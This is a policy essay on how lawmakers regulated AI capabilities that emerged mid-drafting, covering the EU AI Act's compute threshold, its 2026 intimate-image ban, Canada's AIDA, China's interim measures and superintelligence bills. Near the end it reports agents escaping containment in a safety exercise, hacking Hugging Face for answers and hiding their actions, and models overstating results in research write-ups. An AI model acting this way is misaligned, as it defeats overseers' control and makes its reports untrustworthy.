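Spain sent member states a fuller version on November 28, in the Council of the EU's *Preparation for the trilogue* (2023). The draft was unfinished, with a note that the definition of "downstream provider" would be added later. To explain why the upper tier of duties was needed, it described models with systemic risk as those with high-impact capabilities whose outputs "may not be known and understood" when developers build and release them.

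The next version, *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), dates from December 6, the day the final trilogue began. It differs on several important points from the version of eight days earlier.

| Point | November 28 | December 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute above which a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities | 10^26 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
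| Number of business users | 10,000 created a presumption of significant market impact | No such presumption |
| Standardized model evaluation | All general-purpose models | Models with systemic risk only |
| Adversarial testing | No separate duty | Duty for models with systemic risk |
| How the Commission changes the threshold | Implementing act | Delegated act |

The duties had become lighter for most models and heavier for the few most capable ones. The last row shows a concession to Parliament, which can block a delegated act but not an implementing act.

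The negotiators reached a political agreement on December 8, after 36 hours of talks, according to Gstrein and colleagues. Under the deal, every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training content. Providers of open-source models are exempt from some of these requirements. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate and test their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect their models against theft and attack.

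The three governments got codes of practice as a way to show compliance with binding duties, not the self-regulation they had wanted in place of those duties. Parliament kept its binding duties on models but had to accept that the more demanding ones would apply to only a handful of companies.

### Where 10^25 came from

The idea of measuring a model by its training compute came late in the negotiations. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* credits the suggestion to a research center on AI governance and also points to a prominent July 2023 paper, which gave 10^26 FLOP as an example of a simple cutoff for dangerous models. During the trilogues, negotiators discussed figures from 10^21 to 10^26. With a 100,000-fold range under discussion, they clearly had no measurement tying a given amount of compute to a particular danger.

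Three days after the deal, the European Commission explained the 10^25 threshold in a set of questions and answers, *Artificial Intelligence* (2023). It said the threshold captured the most advanced models of the time, "namely OpenAI's GPT-4 and likely Google DeepMind's Gemini". It also said that the capabilities of models above the threshold were "not yet well enough understood" and that these models could pose systemic risks, so it considered it reasonable to give their providers extra duties. The Commission called compute a "first proxy" for capability and noted that it could change the threshold later.

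The drafters appear to have decided which models they wanted to cover and then looked for a compute threshold that would cover them. This may explain why the threshold fell from 10^26 FLOP in the November draft to 10^25 in December. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training compute at roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is between the two. Under the November draft, GPT-4 could have entered the upper tier anyway because of its many business users. Once the negotiators dropped the presumption based on business users, a threshold of 10^26 would probably have left the tier empty on the day of the deal, unless officials designated a model individually.

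The European Commission's later *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* states that the threshold is meant to single out the most advanced models at any given time, and that training a model that reaches it costs tens of millions of euros. This fits the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities, which compares a model with the most advanced ones, but it differs from the reason given in 2023. The most advanced models are not necessarily the least understood. If the aim is to cover the leading models, the threshold should rise as developers use more compute. If the aim is to cover models that nobody understands well, it should rise only when researchers have learned enough about the models just above it. A drafter who picks a number under pressure should at least record which aim it serves, because whoever revises it will need to know.

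### Four moves open to a drafter

The drafts show four ways a legislator can handle a new technology that arrives midway through a negotiation: exclude it, fit it into an existing category, insert a placeholder and delegate the content, or write a new chapter. To compare these options, consider an employer who uses a general-purpose chatbot to rank job applicants and a criminal who uses the same chatbot to prepare a cyberattack.

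| Text | Ranking applicants | Preparing a cyberattack |
|---|---|---|
| Slovenia, 2021 | The employer takes on the provider's duties, and the chatbot's maker has none | No duty on the maker |
| France, May 2022 | The maker has most high-risk duties, unless it validly excluded such uses | At most a duty to act on misuse once detected |
| Council, December 2022 | The maker has all high-risk duties once the implementing act applies, with the same exception | At most a duty to act on misuse once detected |
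| Parliament, June 2023 | The model's developer must reduce foreseeable risks | The same duty applies |
| Deal of December 2023 | The developer must document the model and inform companies that build on it | The developer must assess and reduce the risk if the model is in the upper tier |

Excluding a new technology from a law is quick and clear, and it costs developers nothing. It also makes sense when the companies that use a component can test it themselves and nearly all the danger comes from how they use it. Neither condition held for general-purpose models. France, which held the presidency after Slovenia, abandoned Slovenia's exclusion half a year before ChatGPT brought these models to public attention. Exclusion also tends to look more settled than it is. If the Act had passed with Article 52a, developers could have argued that the legislature had deliberately left them out, and anyone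 who wanted to include them would have needed a new law.

Using an existing category saves drafting time because the requirements and enforcement bodies are already there. It works if the category's key concept still makes sense for the new technology. The high-risk category depended on a system's intended purpose, but France's text replaced that purpose with every possible high-risk use, which removed the limit that had made the duties manageable. The category covered hiring, credit, education and policing because the Commission had listed those areas in 2021, so even perfect compliance would have done little about cyberattacks or biological weapons. One useful duty in France's text required the maker of a general-purpose system to give information to the companies that built on it. That duty doesn't depend on predicting what the model will be able to do, and a version of it is in the Act's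 final text.

The placeholder arguably coped best with surprise. The Czech text specified little, so ChatGPT's appearance did not make it absurd, and it gave the Council an agreed position to negotiate from. But it let the Commission decide only how the high-risk requirements would apply to general-purpose systems, not replace them with different ones. If officials had concluded in 2024 that the main danger was a model that helps with cyberattacks, they could not have used the implementing act to require tests for it. The Commission can use a placeholder to respond only to developments that fall within the power the legislature delegates, and in the EU the essential choices have to be in the law itself.

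The placeholder would also have been slow. The Act entered into force on August 1, 2024, so an 18-month deadline would have expired on February 1, 2026, six months after the duties in the new chapter started on August 2, 2025. The Act might have passed sooner without a fight over foundation models, so the deadline might have come earlier. Even so, developers would have had to wait for the Commission to tell them what their duties were, which was Bitkom's complaint.

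A new chapter was the only option that became law, and the only one that could attach duties to the model itself for dangers outside the high-risk list. It was also the most demanding option. Spain told the other governments that the new rules would require more centralized oversight, so the Council of the EU note proposed an AI Office inside the Commission, a scientific panel and a larger role for the board of member states. A drafter considering a new chapter should take these institutions into account. Before the duties begin, they need staff who understand the models.

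In a new chapter of the final text, the legislature decided who would have duties and of what kind, and left the detail to codes of practice and later Commission acts. This division seems better than the Czech one because it delegated the part that depended on missing knowledge, such as how to test a model. The Czech text also postponed adapting the duties, but it had already committed the Commission to a list of requirements written for other products.

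### Two verdicts on the late chapter

Supporters of the chapter say it kept the Act from being out of date when it passed. Gstrein and colleagues see it as a shift from reactive to proactive regulation, which may ease the worry that law always lags behind technology. Without the chapter, the EU would have finished a major AI law at the end of 2023 that barely addressed GPT-4, and companies building on such models would have had duties they could not fully meet. On cost, *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* argues that the stricter provisions target a small number of companies but help the many that build on their models.

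Calling the negotiators "proactive" is generous, because they acted after ChatGPT had become a mass product and set the threshold to catch a model released nine months earlier. They did act before other legislatures and before any proven catastrophe. The breadth of the recitals is better evidence that they were proactive. The December 6 draft mentions weapons development, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, models that copy themselves, and loss of human control. None of these appears in the list of high-risk uses that the Commission described after the deal, so a law limited to that list would not have covered them.

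Critics say that the negotiators wrote the chapter in haste and without a proper assessment of its effects. The drafts support the first charge. The final deal came only 45 days after the trilogue for which no draft articles existed, in a negotiation that had lasted more than two and a half years. The December 6 draft contains errors that a careful reader would have caught. One ground for putting a model in the upper tier was that it had capabilities or impact equivalent to those in "points a) and b)", but this ground had itself become point b) after the business-user criterion was deleted. Another provision made an exception for "paragraph 1(e)" of an article whose first paragraph now stopped at (d). Lawyers had time to correct such slips before the Act appeared in the Official Journal in July 2024, but they could not reopen the political choices made during the marathon talks.

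In the negotiators' defense, they had earlier work to draw on by October 24. Parliament had adopted detailed duties in June, and both institutions had debated general-purpose AI since 2021 or 2022. Members of Parliament then had three months to object before Parliament approved the finished Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. Gstrein and colleagues still list democratic legitimacy as an open question, along with enforcement and the Act's ability to keep up with later technology.

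The complaint about impact assessment is stronger. The Commission's 2021 assessment covered a proposal with no rules for general-purpose models, and no comparable study accompanied the new chapter. The Czech presidency had promised a detailed assessment before any duty took effect, but it did so in its explanatory note and not in Article 4b itself. The compromise dropped this step. Under a 2016 agreement between the three institutions, Parliament and the Council assess the impact of their own substantial amendments when they consider it "appropriate and necessary", so they can easily skip the study when time is short.

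Even in 2023, officials conducting an assessment could have estimated how many companies each threshold from 10^21 to 10^26 would cover, what documentation and testing would cost them, and how soon European companies would reach the upper tier. Those estimates would have been useful in November, when three governments were arguing about the burden on Aleph Alpha and Mistral without public figures. A few economists and engineers could have produced rough estimates in several weeks.

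But no assessment could have provided a reliable test for the dangers in the recitals, because researchers had not invented one. *Recital 111* of the final Act, reprinted by Mishcon de Reya, acknowledges that people may understand a model's full range of capabilities better once it is on the market. With more time, the negotiators would have produced a clearer text and a better estimate of costs, but they still would not have known at what point models become dangerous. Waiting to find out would have meant handing the file to a new Parliament while the models stayed outside the law.

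## Other capabilities that appeared while a law was being drafted

The EU was amending the AI Act in early 2026 when users of a popular chatbot began making sexual images of real people, and a ban on systems that make such images applied by December. Canada's parliament had been considering its first AI law for five months when ChatGPT came out, and never passed it. China's regulators took about seven months to write rules for ChatGPT's Chinese rivals, and labeled the rules interim.

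### How the intimate-image ban entered the AI Act

The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (November 2025) proposed amending the AI Act, mainly to postpone some duties and reduce paperwork. It described the changes as "technical in nature" and offered no impact assessment, on the grounds that there were no real policy options to compare. It did not propose a ban on intimate images.

An app called DeepNude could already undress people in photographs in 2019. The scale increased in January 2026 because Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, let anyone do it with a short request. Users made thousands of nude images of people, including minors, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026).

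Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council includes ban on AI* reported that France and Spain pressed the other governments for a ban, with German and Slovak support. In comments collected by the Council of the EU (2026), Ireland agreed but asked for "careful and appropriate drafting" to avoid unintended consequences. The Council added the ban to its negotiating position on March 13, about ten weeks after the outcry began, and Parliament included a similar one in its own position that month. They reached a deal on May 7. According to a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the final text sets out the conditions for the ban in more detail than either position did.

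EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by digital rights groups, calls the harm real and severe but the ban "rushed". Under Article 112 of the AI Act, the Commission already reviews the list of prohibited practices every year and can propose additions. EDRi argues that this route would have allowed proper consultation, particularly with the people most affected. It would also have taken longer, because Parliament and the Council would then have had to negotiate and pass any proposal.

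### What the clause prohibits

As adopted, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) adds two prohibitions to Article 5 of the AI Act. One concerns realistic images, video, audio or similar material that shows an identifiable person's intimate parts, or shows that person in sexually explicit activities, without their explicit consent. The other concerns child sexual abuse material, regardless of consent.

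A provider, the company that puts a system on the market, can break the law in two ways. The simpler is to offer a system intended to make such material. An app advertised as able to undress classmates is illegal whatever filters it has.

The other situation covers systems built for something else, such as a general image generator. Here a regulator has to establish all of the following:

- The system's design, training, capabilities or user interface make the prohibited output "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible".
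- Users can get that output without significant technical modification of the system.
- The system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to reliably prevent the output, taking foreseeable misuse into account, and to correct misuse that the provider observes or learns of from reports.

An image generator is therefore legal if it refuses such requests and its maker promptly fixes the gaps that users find, even if someone occasionally gets past the filter. Without a filter, it is illegal even if nobody designed it for abuse.

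The ban on use is narrower. It applies to deployers, the AI Act's term for those who use a system, only when they use it to make the prohibited material. The Act's definition excludes people acting in a personal, non-professional capacity. The clause applies to the company behind an undressing app, but not to a teenager who uses the app to make a fake nude image of a classmate, though doing so may be a crime under national law.

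### Why the ability itself stays legal

The Council's first version banned systems "capable of generating, manipulating or reproducing" intimate material. A separate paragraph defined "capable" to cover only the two situations described above. Parliament avoided the word and banned systems that generate such images. Its version exempted providers with "effective safety measures" and added that the ban would not stop anyone from developing the capability. The negotiators' working table, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows these versions beside the agreed text. The agreed text drops "capable" and moves Parliament's assurance about development into a recital.

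Legislators had good reasons not to ban the capability. A model that can draw realistic bodies and realistic faces can usually combine them, and illustrators, clothing retailers and doctors have legitimate uses for both. Whether an image is legal can also depend on whether the person shown consented, which nobody can tell from the image. A laboratory test can therefore measure how often a model produces realistic nudes of real people, but not how often it does so without their consent.

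In *Addition to the AI Act*, a policy brief for the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) support the ban but point out that developers can almost never guarantee that users won't get around a safeguard. If the law held providers liable for every possible misuse, it would threaten nearly every image generator, including open-source ones. They want the ban to cover only systems without adequate safeguards, and the law to hold people who remove the safeguards from someone else's model responsible for the result.

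The adopted text largely follows that approach, and a recital adds that the corrective measures expected of a provider depend on how it released the system, for instance as open source. This seems fair to developers, but it may leave victims with little recourse, because the original developer is usually easy to find while the person who removes the safeguards may be anonymous and outside the EU.

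### Words that remain open

The material is fairly well defined. The recitals list the body parts, exclude cartoons, and do not count brightening an existing intimate photograph as manipulating it. Most of the uncertainty is about how good the safeguards have to be.

Suppose a filter fails once in 10,000 attempts. A user who tries 100 times has about a 1 percent chance of getting a prohibited image, so the result is hardly reproducible for that user. But if all users together make ten million attempts, the provider can foresee about 1,000 such images. The regulation sets no maximum failure rate, and whether this filter can "reliably prevent" the output depends on whether a court considers one user's attempts or all users' attempts combined.

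The Council's version addressed part of this problem by explaining in a recital that an output could still count as reproducible even if users needed particular prompts or repeated attempts to get it. The adopted recital omits that explanation. Providers may argue that the negotiators rejected the idea, and regulators may reply that it was too obvious to state.

The negotiators also replaced "effective" safeguards with "reasonable and adequate" ones, a standard that a safeguard can meet even if it sometimes fails. But the article still requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the output, while the recital accepts those that match the state of the art and "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. A recital can help a court interpret an article but cannot override it. If courts follow the recital, the duty will become stricter as the industry's filters improve, even without an amendment. A small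 developer would then have to keep track of what the best-funded companies do.

"Significant technical modification" is also ambiguous. Many people who run open image models on their own computers install small add-on files that change what the model draws. Installing one takes minutes, but it can give the model an ability that its developer tried to remove. If significance depends on the user's effort, this modification is minor and the original developer may be liable, but if it depends on the effect, the modification is major and the developer probably isn't liable.

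EDRi worries that vague wording will make companies filter too much, including sexual health information and consensual adult content. This is plausible because a provider that blocks too little risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*), while the ban has no penalty for blocking too much. EDRi also insists that a provider should not be liable merely because someone can jailbreak its system (trick it into ignoring its safeguards). The adopted text largely meets this demand. A jailbreak alone does not make a system illegal, but a provider that knows of an easy one and doesn't fix it would have trouble calling its safeguards adequate.

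Nobody yet knows how regulators will interpret these words, because the ban has applied only since December 2, 2026. A week earlier, 81 members of Parliament had complained that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework to enforce it, The Brussels Times reported. This gap matters more for small nudification apps than for Grok, because under the same 2026 law the Commission's AI Office alone supervises AI systems built into very large online platforms such as X.

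### Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act

Canada's government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27. AIDA would have imposed duties on companies responsible for "high-impact systems", but it left the government to define those systems later by regulation. In a March 2023 companion document, the government estimated that writing the regulations would take about two years after the bill passed.

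ChatGPT came out five and a half months after the bill was introduced. The government could arguably have brought chatbots within AIDA's definition by regulation, without changing the bill. The EU Council's placeholder for general-purpose AI had a similar advantage and a similar weakness. Critics of AIDA objected that the government was asking Parliament to approve a law without knowing which systems it would cover.

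François-Philippe Champagne, the minister responsible, announced amendments in September 2023 that were meant to address both this criticism and ChatGPT. He sent the text to the House of Commons industry committee on November 28, almost a year after ChatGPT's release. The amendments named seven classes of high-impact system, including systems used in hiring, health care and policing. They also added duties for general-purpose systems, defined as those designed for use in many fields, including some their developers had not contemplated. Developers would have had to assess and reduce risks before release, and try to ensure that people could recognize AI-generated text, images and sound.

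Champagne's amendments filled the main gap in the bill, but they also in effect gave the committee a new bill to study. Some members complained that they had spent months hearing witnesses on a text the minister now wanted to rewrite. In spring 2024 the committee started going through Bill C-27 clause by clause, beginning with the privacy parts, where the parties disagreed on several points. It had not reached AIDA by January 6, 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau had the parliamentary session ended. Under Canadian practice, this also ended every unfinished government bill.

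It is hard to say how much ChatGPT contributed to this outcome. The Liberal government had no majority, critics had complained from the start that it had not consulted the public, and the committee stalled over privacy, not AI. The amendments probably delayed AIDA, but the bill might well have lapsed anyway. The government had also published a voluntary code for developers of advanced generative systems in September 2023, which remained after the bill lapsed. In mid-2025 the new minister for AI, Evan Solomon, said that the government would not bring AIDA back wholesale.

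### China's interim measures

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, and two ministries issued a rule on synthetic media on November 25, 2022, five days before ChatGPT's release. It covered deepfakes and some text generation, but the regulators decided that chatbots needed a separate rule. The Cyberspace Administration published a draft on April 11, 2023, the same day the technology company Alibaba unveiled its chatbot. After a month of public comment and two more months of revision, seven agencies issued the final text in July, and it took effect on August 15.

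The agencies relaxed many of the draft's requirements.

| Point | April draft | July text |
|---|---|---|
| Development and internal use, with no service to the public in China | Not expressly excluded | Expressly excluded |
| Generated content | Must be true and accurate | Providers take effective measures to improve accuracy and reliability |
| Training data | Providers guarantee that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers take effective measures to improve these qualities |
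| Response to prohibited output | Retrain the model or take similar steps within three months to prevent a repeat | Stop the output promptly, correct the model and report to the authorities, with no fixed period for retraining |
| Security assessment before launch | All services to the public | Services that could influence public opinion or mobilize people |
| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan where other laws set no penalty | No separate fines; penalties come from other laws |

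Many of these changes replaced a duty to guarantee a result with a duty to make an effort. No developer in 2023 could ensure that all of a chatbot's answers were true, so every provider would have been breaking the law from the first day under the April draft. The EU's negotiators made a similar change three years later, when they replaced "effective" with "reasonable and adequate". Drafters in both places wanted to regulate the output of generative models, which nobody could fully control.

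The July text is milder than the draft on technical points, but the agencies kept the political requirements. Services must still uphold "core socialist values" and must not produce content that undermines state power or national unity.

They also changed the title from "Measures" to "Interim Measures", a label Chinese agencies often use for rules they expect to revise. The change has little legal effect, because the text has no expiry date and binds companies like any other rule of its kind. But companies can tell from the label that the details are not settled, and a later revision will look planned rather than like an admission of error.

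The agencies could leave terms vague because they supervise the companies directly and can add detail quickly. In February 2024 a national standards committee published a technical document with numerical tests. In one test, a provider's staff check a random sample of at least 1,000 of their model's answers, and at least 90 percent must be acceptable. By the end of 2024 the Cyberspace Administration had registered 302 generative AI services. The measures clearly did not stop the industry from growing, but we can't tell from this whether they made the services safer.

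### Why Canada's bill failed and the other texts took effect

| | EU image ban | Canada's AIDA | China's measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| What appeared | Mass use of Grok to undress people | ChatGPT | ChatGPT and Chinese rivals |
| Time until lawmakers had a text | About ten weeks | Almost a year | Four and a half months |
| Time until the rule applied | Nearly eleven months | Never | Eight and a half months |
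| Scope of the new text | Two kinds of output | Seven classes of system and all general-purpose systems | All generative services offered to the public |
| Outcome | Applies since December 2026 | Lapsed in January 2025 | In force since August 2023 |

Three cases are too few to establish a general rule, and the EU ban differs from AIDA in several ways. The ban addressed a visible harm, its text was narrow, and the legislature was able to finish it. Comparing AIDA with laws that share some of its features helps separate these factors.

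AIDA's broad scope alone does not explain its failure. China's measures were also broad and were finished within months, but no legislature had to vote on them, so a drafter in a democracy can learn very little from their speed. The AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models is a better comparison because it dealt with the same technology in the same years, was at least as broad, and passed an elected parliament.

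Legislators seem to have been able to agree on stricter rules when the scope was narrower. The EU could ban certain image generators outright because the ban affects almost no legitimate uses. Banning all generative AI that might cause harm would mean banning nearly all of it, and the broader texts mostly require developers to assess, reduce or improve something instead.

Visible harm helped the EU legislators agree quickly. The images and the victims already existed, so legislators did not need to forecast the harm. The Council and Parliament arrived at similar bans in the same month. They also had existing law to borrow from. The clause takes its definition of child sexual abuse material from a 2011 directive, and its wording on consent resembles that of EU data protection law. China's regulators likewise reused categories of forbidden content from earlier internet rules. Canada's drafters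 could rely on human rights law for discrimination, but they had no comparable definition of the harm a general-purpose system might do.

The ability to mass-produce intimate images was therefore nearly characterized by the time the EU banned it. People could recognize the output and understood the damage, and only the reliability of safeguards remained hard to measure. The ban is good evidence that a legislature can react quickly to a harm people can already see, but much weaker evidence about a danger researchers only suspect, such as a model that might help someone build a biological weapon.

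Timing probably mattered at least as much as the subject. The EU ban was part of a law that also postponed duties due to start on August 2, 2026. Parliament and the Council wanted the postponement in force before that date, so the whole law had a deadline, and their presidents signed it on July 8. The general-purpose chapter also had a deadline, the 2024 elections. Bill C-27 had no such deadline, and it had not passed when the session ended.

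Attaching a new rule to a larger bill can therefore speed it up or delay it, depending on the rest of the bill. It also makes support for the rule harder to judge. In June 2026 Parliament approved the EU package by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Digital Watch's *European Parliament backs AI Act simplification and nudifier app ban*. Members who liked the ban but disliked the postponement could not vote for one without the other, and EDRi had urged them to reject both. In Canada, the House of Commons voted on AIDA separately from the privacy parts at an early stage in April 2023, but then sent all three parts to the same committee as one bill. If it had split the bill then, the committee could have taken up AIDA without first settling the dispute over privacy.

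## Defining a capability that does not yet exist

The EU's negotiators could write their ban on intimate images quickly because they had already seen examples. A drafter who wants to regulate a machine that outthinks people, or one that does AI research by itself, has no example to describe and must base the wording on a forecast. Courts may then have to apply that wording to something the drafter did not imagine.

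In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) distinguish conceptual definitions, which explain what a thing is, from operational ones, which let an official recognize it. They wrote both kinds for "AI model" and "AI system" after reviewing 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory and policy documents. In their operational version, a model consists of trained parameters and an architecture, and a system adds other components, such as an interface. They could identify these features by examining existing language models. Nobody can examine a capability that does not yet exist, so any operational definition of it is partly a guess.

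Drafters often define AI by comparing it with people. Sun and colleagues cite earlier research that found AI researchers tend to define AI by its technical functions, while policymakers tend to compare it with human thinking and behavior. This comparison doesn't go out of date when the technology changes, but it leaves unclear which people and kinds of thinking the legislature meant.

### Three tests for a draft definition

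A drafter can find many of the weaknesses in a definition before the system exists, by asking three questions about the text.

Whether a developer can tell before acting that the law covers its system depends on which act the law forbids. Before training a model, a developer knows the budget, the data and how earlier models performed, but not what the new model will be able to do. After training, it can test the model. So a ban on releasing a model with a certain ability may give fair notice, while a ban on creating one does not, even if both define the ability in the same way. Fair notice is also a constitutional matter in the United States, where courts can refuse to enforce a criminal law so vague that ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids.

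To check whether a definition accidentally covers existing systems, the drafter should apply its wording literally to products already in use, including old and mundane ones like spam filters and chess programs. Covering an existing system is fine if the legislature means to ban it, but it is a flaw if the sponsors have told their colleagues that the law concerns only future machines.

To test a definition, the drafter should imagine a developer and a regulator who disagree about whether a system meets it, and then describe an experiment whose result both would have to accept. The description needs to specify the tasks, a human comparison group, the tools the system may use, and a passing score. The experiment need not exist yet, but it has to be possible. If both sides could see every result and still disagree, their dispute is about what the definition means, and a judge will have to decide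 that.

### Superintelligence in the Sanders-Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 23, 2026. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause work on the most advanced AI, which it identifies by training compute, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has written safety rules. Violators could go to prison for up to 20 years. The bill is not law, and Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, wrote that it was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

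The sponsors tightened their definition before they introduced the bill. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar from three weeks earlier, covered any system that could "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the introduced text covers any system that exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or that is capable of planning humanity's destruction or disempowerment and carrying out the plan.

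The change makes the definition less likely to cover existing systems. Leading models already match people at programming, translation and much of mathematics, which is arguably a broad range, but beating people in most domains is harder.

Whether a system exceeds human performance in most "domains or tasks" can't be determined without a list of them. Suppose examiners agree on 100 tasks in ten domains, and 60 of the tasks are in programming and mathematics. A system that beats people at only those 60 exceeds human performance in most tasks but in only two of the ten domains. Because the definition covers "domains or tasks", the system is legally a superintelligence. If the examiners had chosen five tasks from each domain, the same system would have beaten people at only 10 of 50 and stayed legal. The result also depends on whether the system has to beat an average adult, a trained professional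 or the best person alive.

By contrast, few people would argue that the disempowerment alternative covers a system now on the market, but no one can run the experiment that would settle a dispute about it. Evaluators can test for some of the abilities that disempowerment would require, such as breaking into computers or persuading people, but then have to argue about whether those abilities together would be enough. A developer accused of building such a system could not prove that it lacked the ability.

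According to a summary by Congress Docket, the definition of artificial superintelligence in Senator Josh Hawley's 2025 bill, S. 2938, includes long-term autonomous operation as well as superhuman cognitive performance. If a system must have both, a program that surpasses humans at mathematics but stops after each answer is not covered. Each added condition makes the law less likely to cover harmless systems, but gives the parties one more thing to measure and dispute.

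Drafters can also avoid defining a capability by regulating something easier to measure. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposal for a coalition led by the United States and China, would limit the compute used to train AI and check compliance by tracking chips. That works for training runs, but the proposal would also ban research "which advances toward artificial superintelligence", and someone would still have to decide which research fits that description.

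### The precursor traits

The Sanders-Casar bill would also ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displays even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic." Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes the text, which defines this as a characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Others, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), are the capacity to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions.

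Reason argues that the bill would outlaw AI that the leading laboratories already have. Its best evidence is the sponsors' own press release, which said current models can "automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions and hack into computers. The bill lists these abilities among its traits. The article adds that the criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

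Definitions of future AI capabilities can cover some unexpected existing systems. Libratus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, beat four leading poker professionals in 2017, partly by bluffing, so it could deceive humans. A spam filter that updates itself from users' reports modifies its own functions. For years, engineers have used software that chooses training settings automatically, which automates a small part of AI research.

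A court could exempt the poker program Libratus by holding that a listed trait counts only when it could really lead to superintelligence. Every case would then depend on whether the trait could do so, which nobody can settle by measurement. If the listed traits count by themselves, the text is clearer for developers but covers Libratus. The drafters would have to choose between these readings and rewrite the text in either case.

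For the leading models, Reason's conclusion seems right on at least two traits. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) recounts how more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise, hacked the company Hugging Face to find answers for their assignment and tried to hide their actions. Sanders cited the attack when announcing the bill, so the sponsors probably meant to cover such models, and this is weak evidence of a drafting accident. Roll Call also reports Casar's assurance that the bill would not pause all AI systems, which is harder to reconcile with a ban on possessing any system with one listed trait.

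Some people who want strict regulation also worry about breadth. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, supports a federal AI agency and thinks a temporary pause, perhaps for years, may be necessary, but says the proposal announced on September 3 "clearly goes too far".

More exact wording would solve part of the problem. For example, instead of "deceive humans", the bill could cover a system that takes steps to hide its actions from the people supervising it. That definition would include the agents that attacked Hugging Face but not Libratus. Evaluators could test for this behavior by giving a model a reason to conceal something and comparing its report with the computer's logs. The bill would still need to set a minimum frequency, since a model that does this once in a million runs is a different problem from one that does it every day.

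Vague terms do less harm in a law that funds research than in one that threatens developers with prison. According to Rep. Sherman's office, the *AI Research and Threat Assessment Act* would develop methods to monitor AI for, and prevent, "self-awareness, ambition, self-preservation, self-replication" and similar traits. Self-replication is fairly easy to test by checking whether a model copies itself to another machine and runs there, but there is no agreed test for self-awareness. Scientists can start studying a trait before it is clearly defined, whereas developers need to know what the term means if they could be imprisoned under the law.

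### Measuring automated AI research

In November Casar proposed a narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, AI that repeatedly designs and builds better AI. Reason notes that the existing bill uses the term only once and never defines it. The closest trait the bill lists is described with two verbs, "automate" and "greatly accelerate", and recent studies give mixed evidence on whether current models do either.

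Epoch AI tested something close to automation in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked two models to invent an AI training method as good as one that human researchers had recently found and the models had not seen. The score was the share of the human method's improvement that the model's method achieved. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 15 percent and Claude Fable 5 scored 2 percent. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups.

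A regulator would have trouble turning this into a legal test. It works only with a discovery that the model has not already encountered, and discoveries get published. Epoch AI also tried two newer models that had already encountered the human method. They did better, and memory may explain some of the difference, but neither fully solved the task. Repeating the test every few months would require a steady supply of unpublished human discoveries, and officials could not rely on the models' own accounts of their performance. A score of 15 percent also does not mean the model can do 15 percent of AI research.

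In METR's November 2026 study, by contrast, Kinniment and colleagues found that public models usually match or beat the skilled humans METR tested on its coding and optimization tasks, and that models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score. Models can therefore do much of the work that goes into research while still failing to make a particular discovery. Current models plainly qualify if "automate" means doing some of the steps, but Epoch AI's result suggests that the two models it tested fall short if it means doing the whole process without people.

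METR published a separate estimate of acceleration in early November. According to Reason, it found Anthropic's models improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate seen from March 2024 to October 2025. METR attributed most of that speed-up to the use of AI in research and development. If AI accounts for between half of the increase and all of it, the rate without AI would have been 1 to 1.5 times the earlier rate, so AI made progress between 33 and 100 percent faster. Whether that is "greatly" faster depends on how the word is interpreted.

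A drafter could replace "greatly accelerate" with a number, such as doubling the speed of research. But nobody can observe how fast the same laboratory would have moved without AI. Researchers can compare teams that do similar tasks with and without it, but this measures the speed of those tasks rather than of research as a whole. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) shows that the overall effect depends on the share of tasks AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how much the remaining tasks hold up the research.

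A standard formula for bottlenecks, simpler than Jones's model, shows how much this matters. If AI makes a share s of the work k times faster and the other steps take as long as before, research as a whole speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − s) + s / k).

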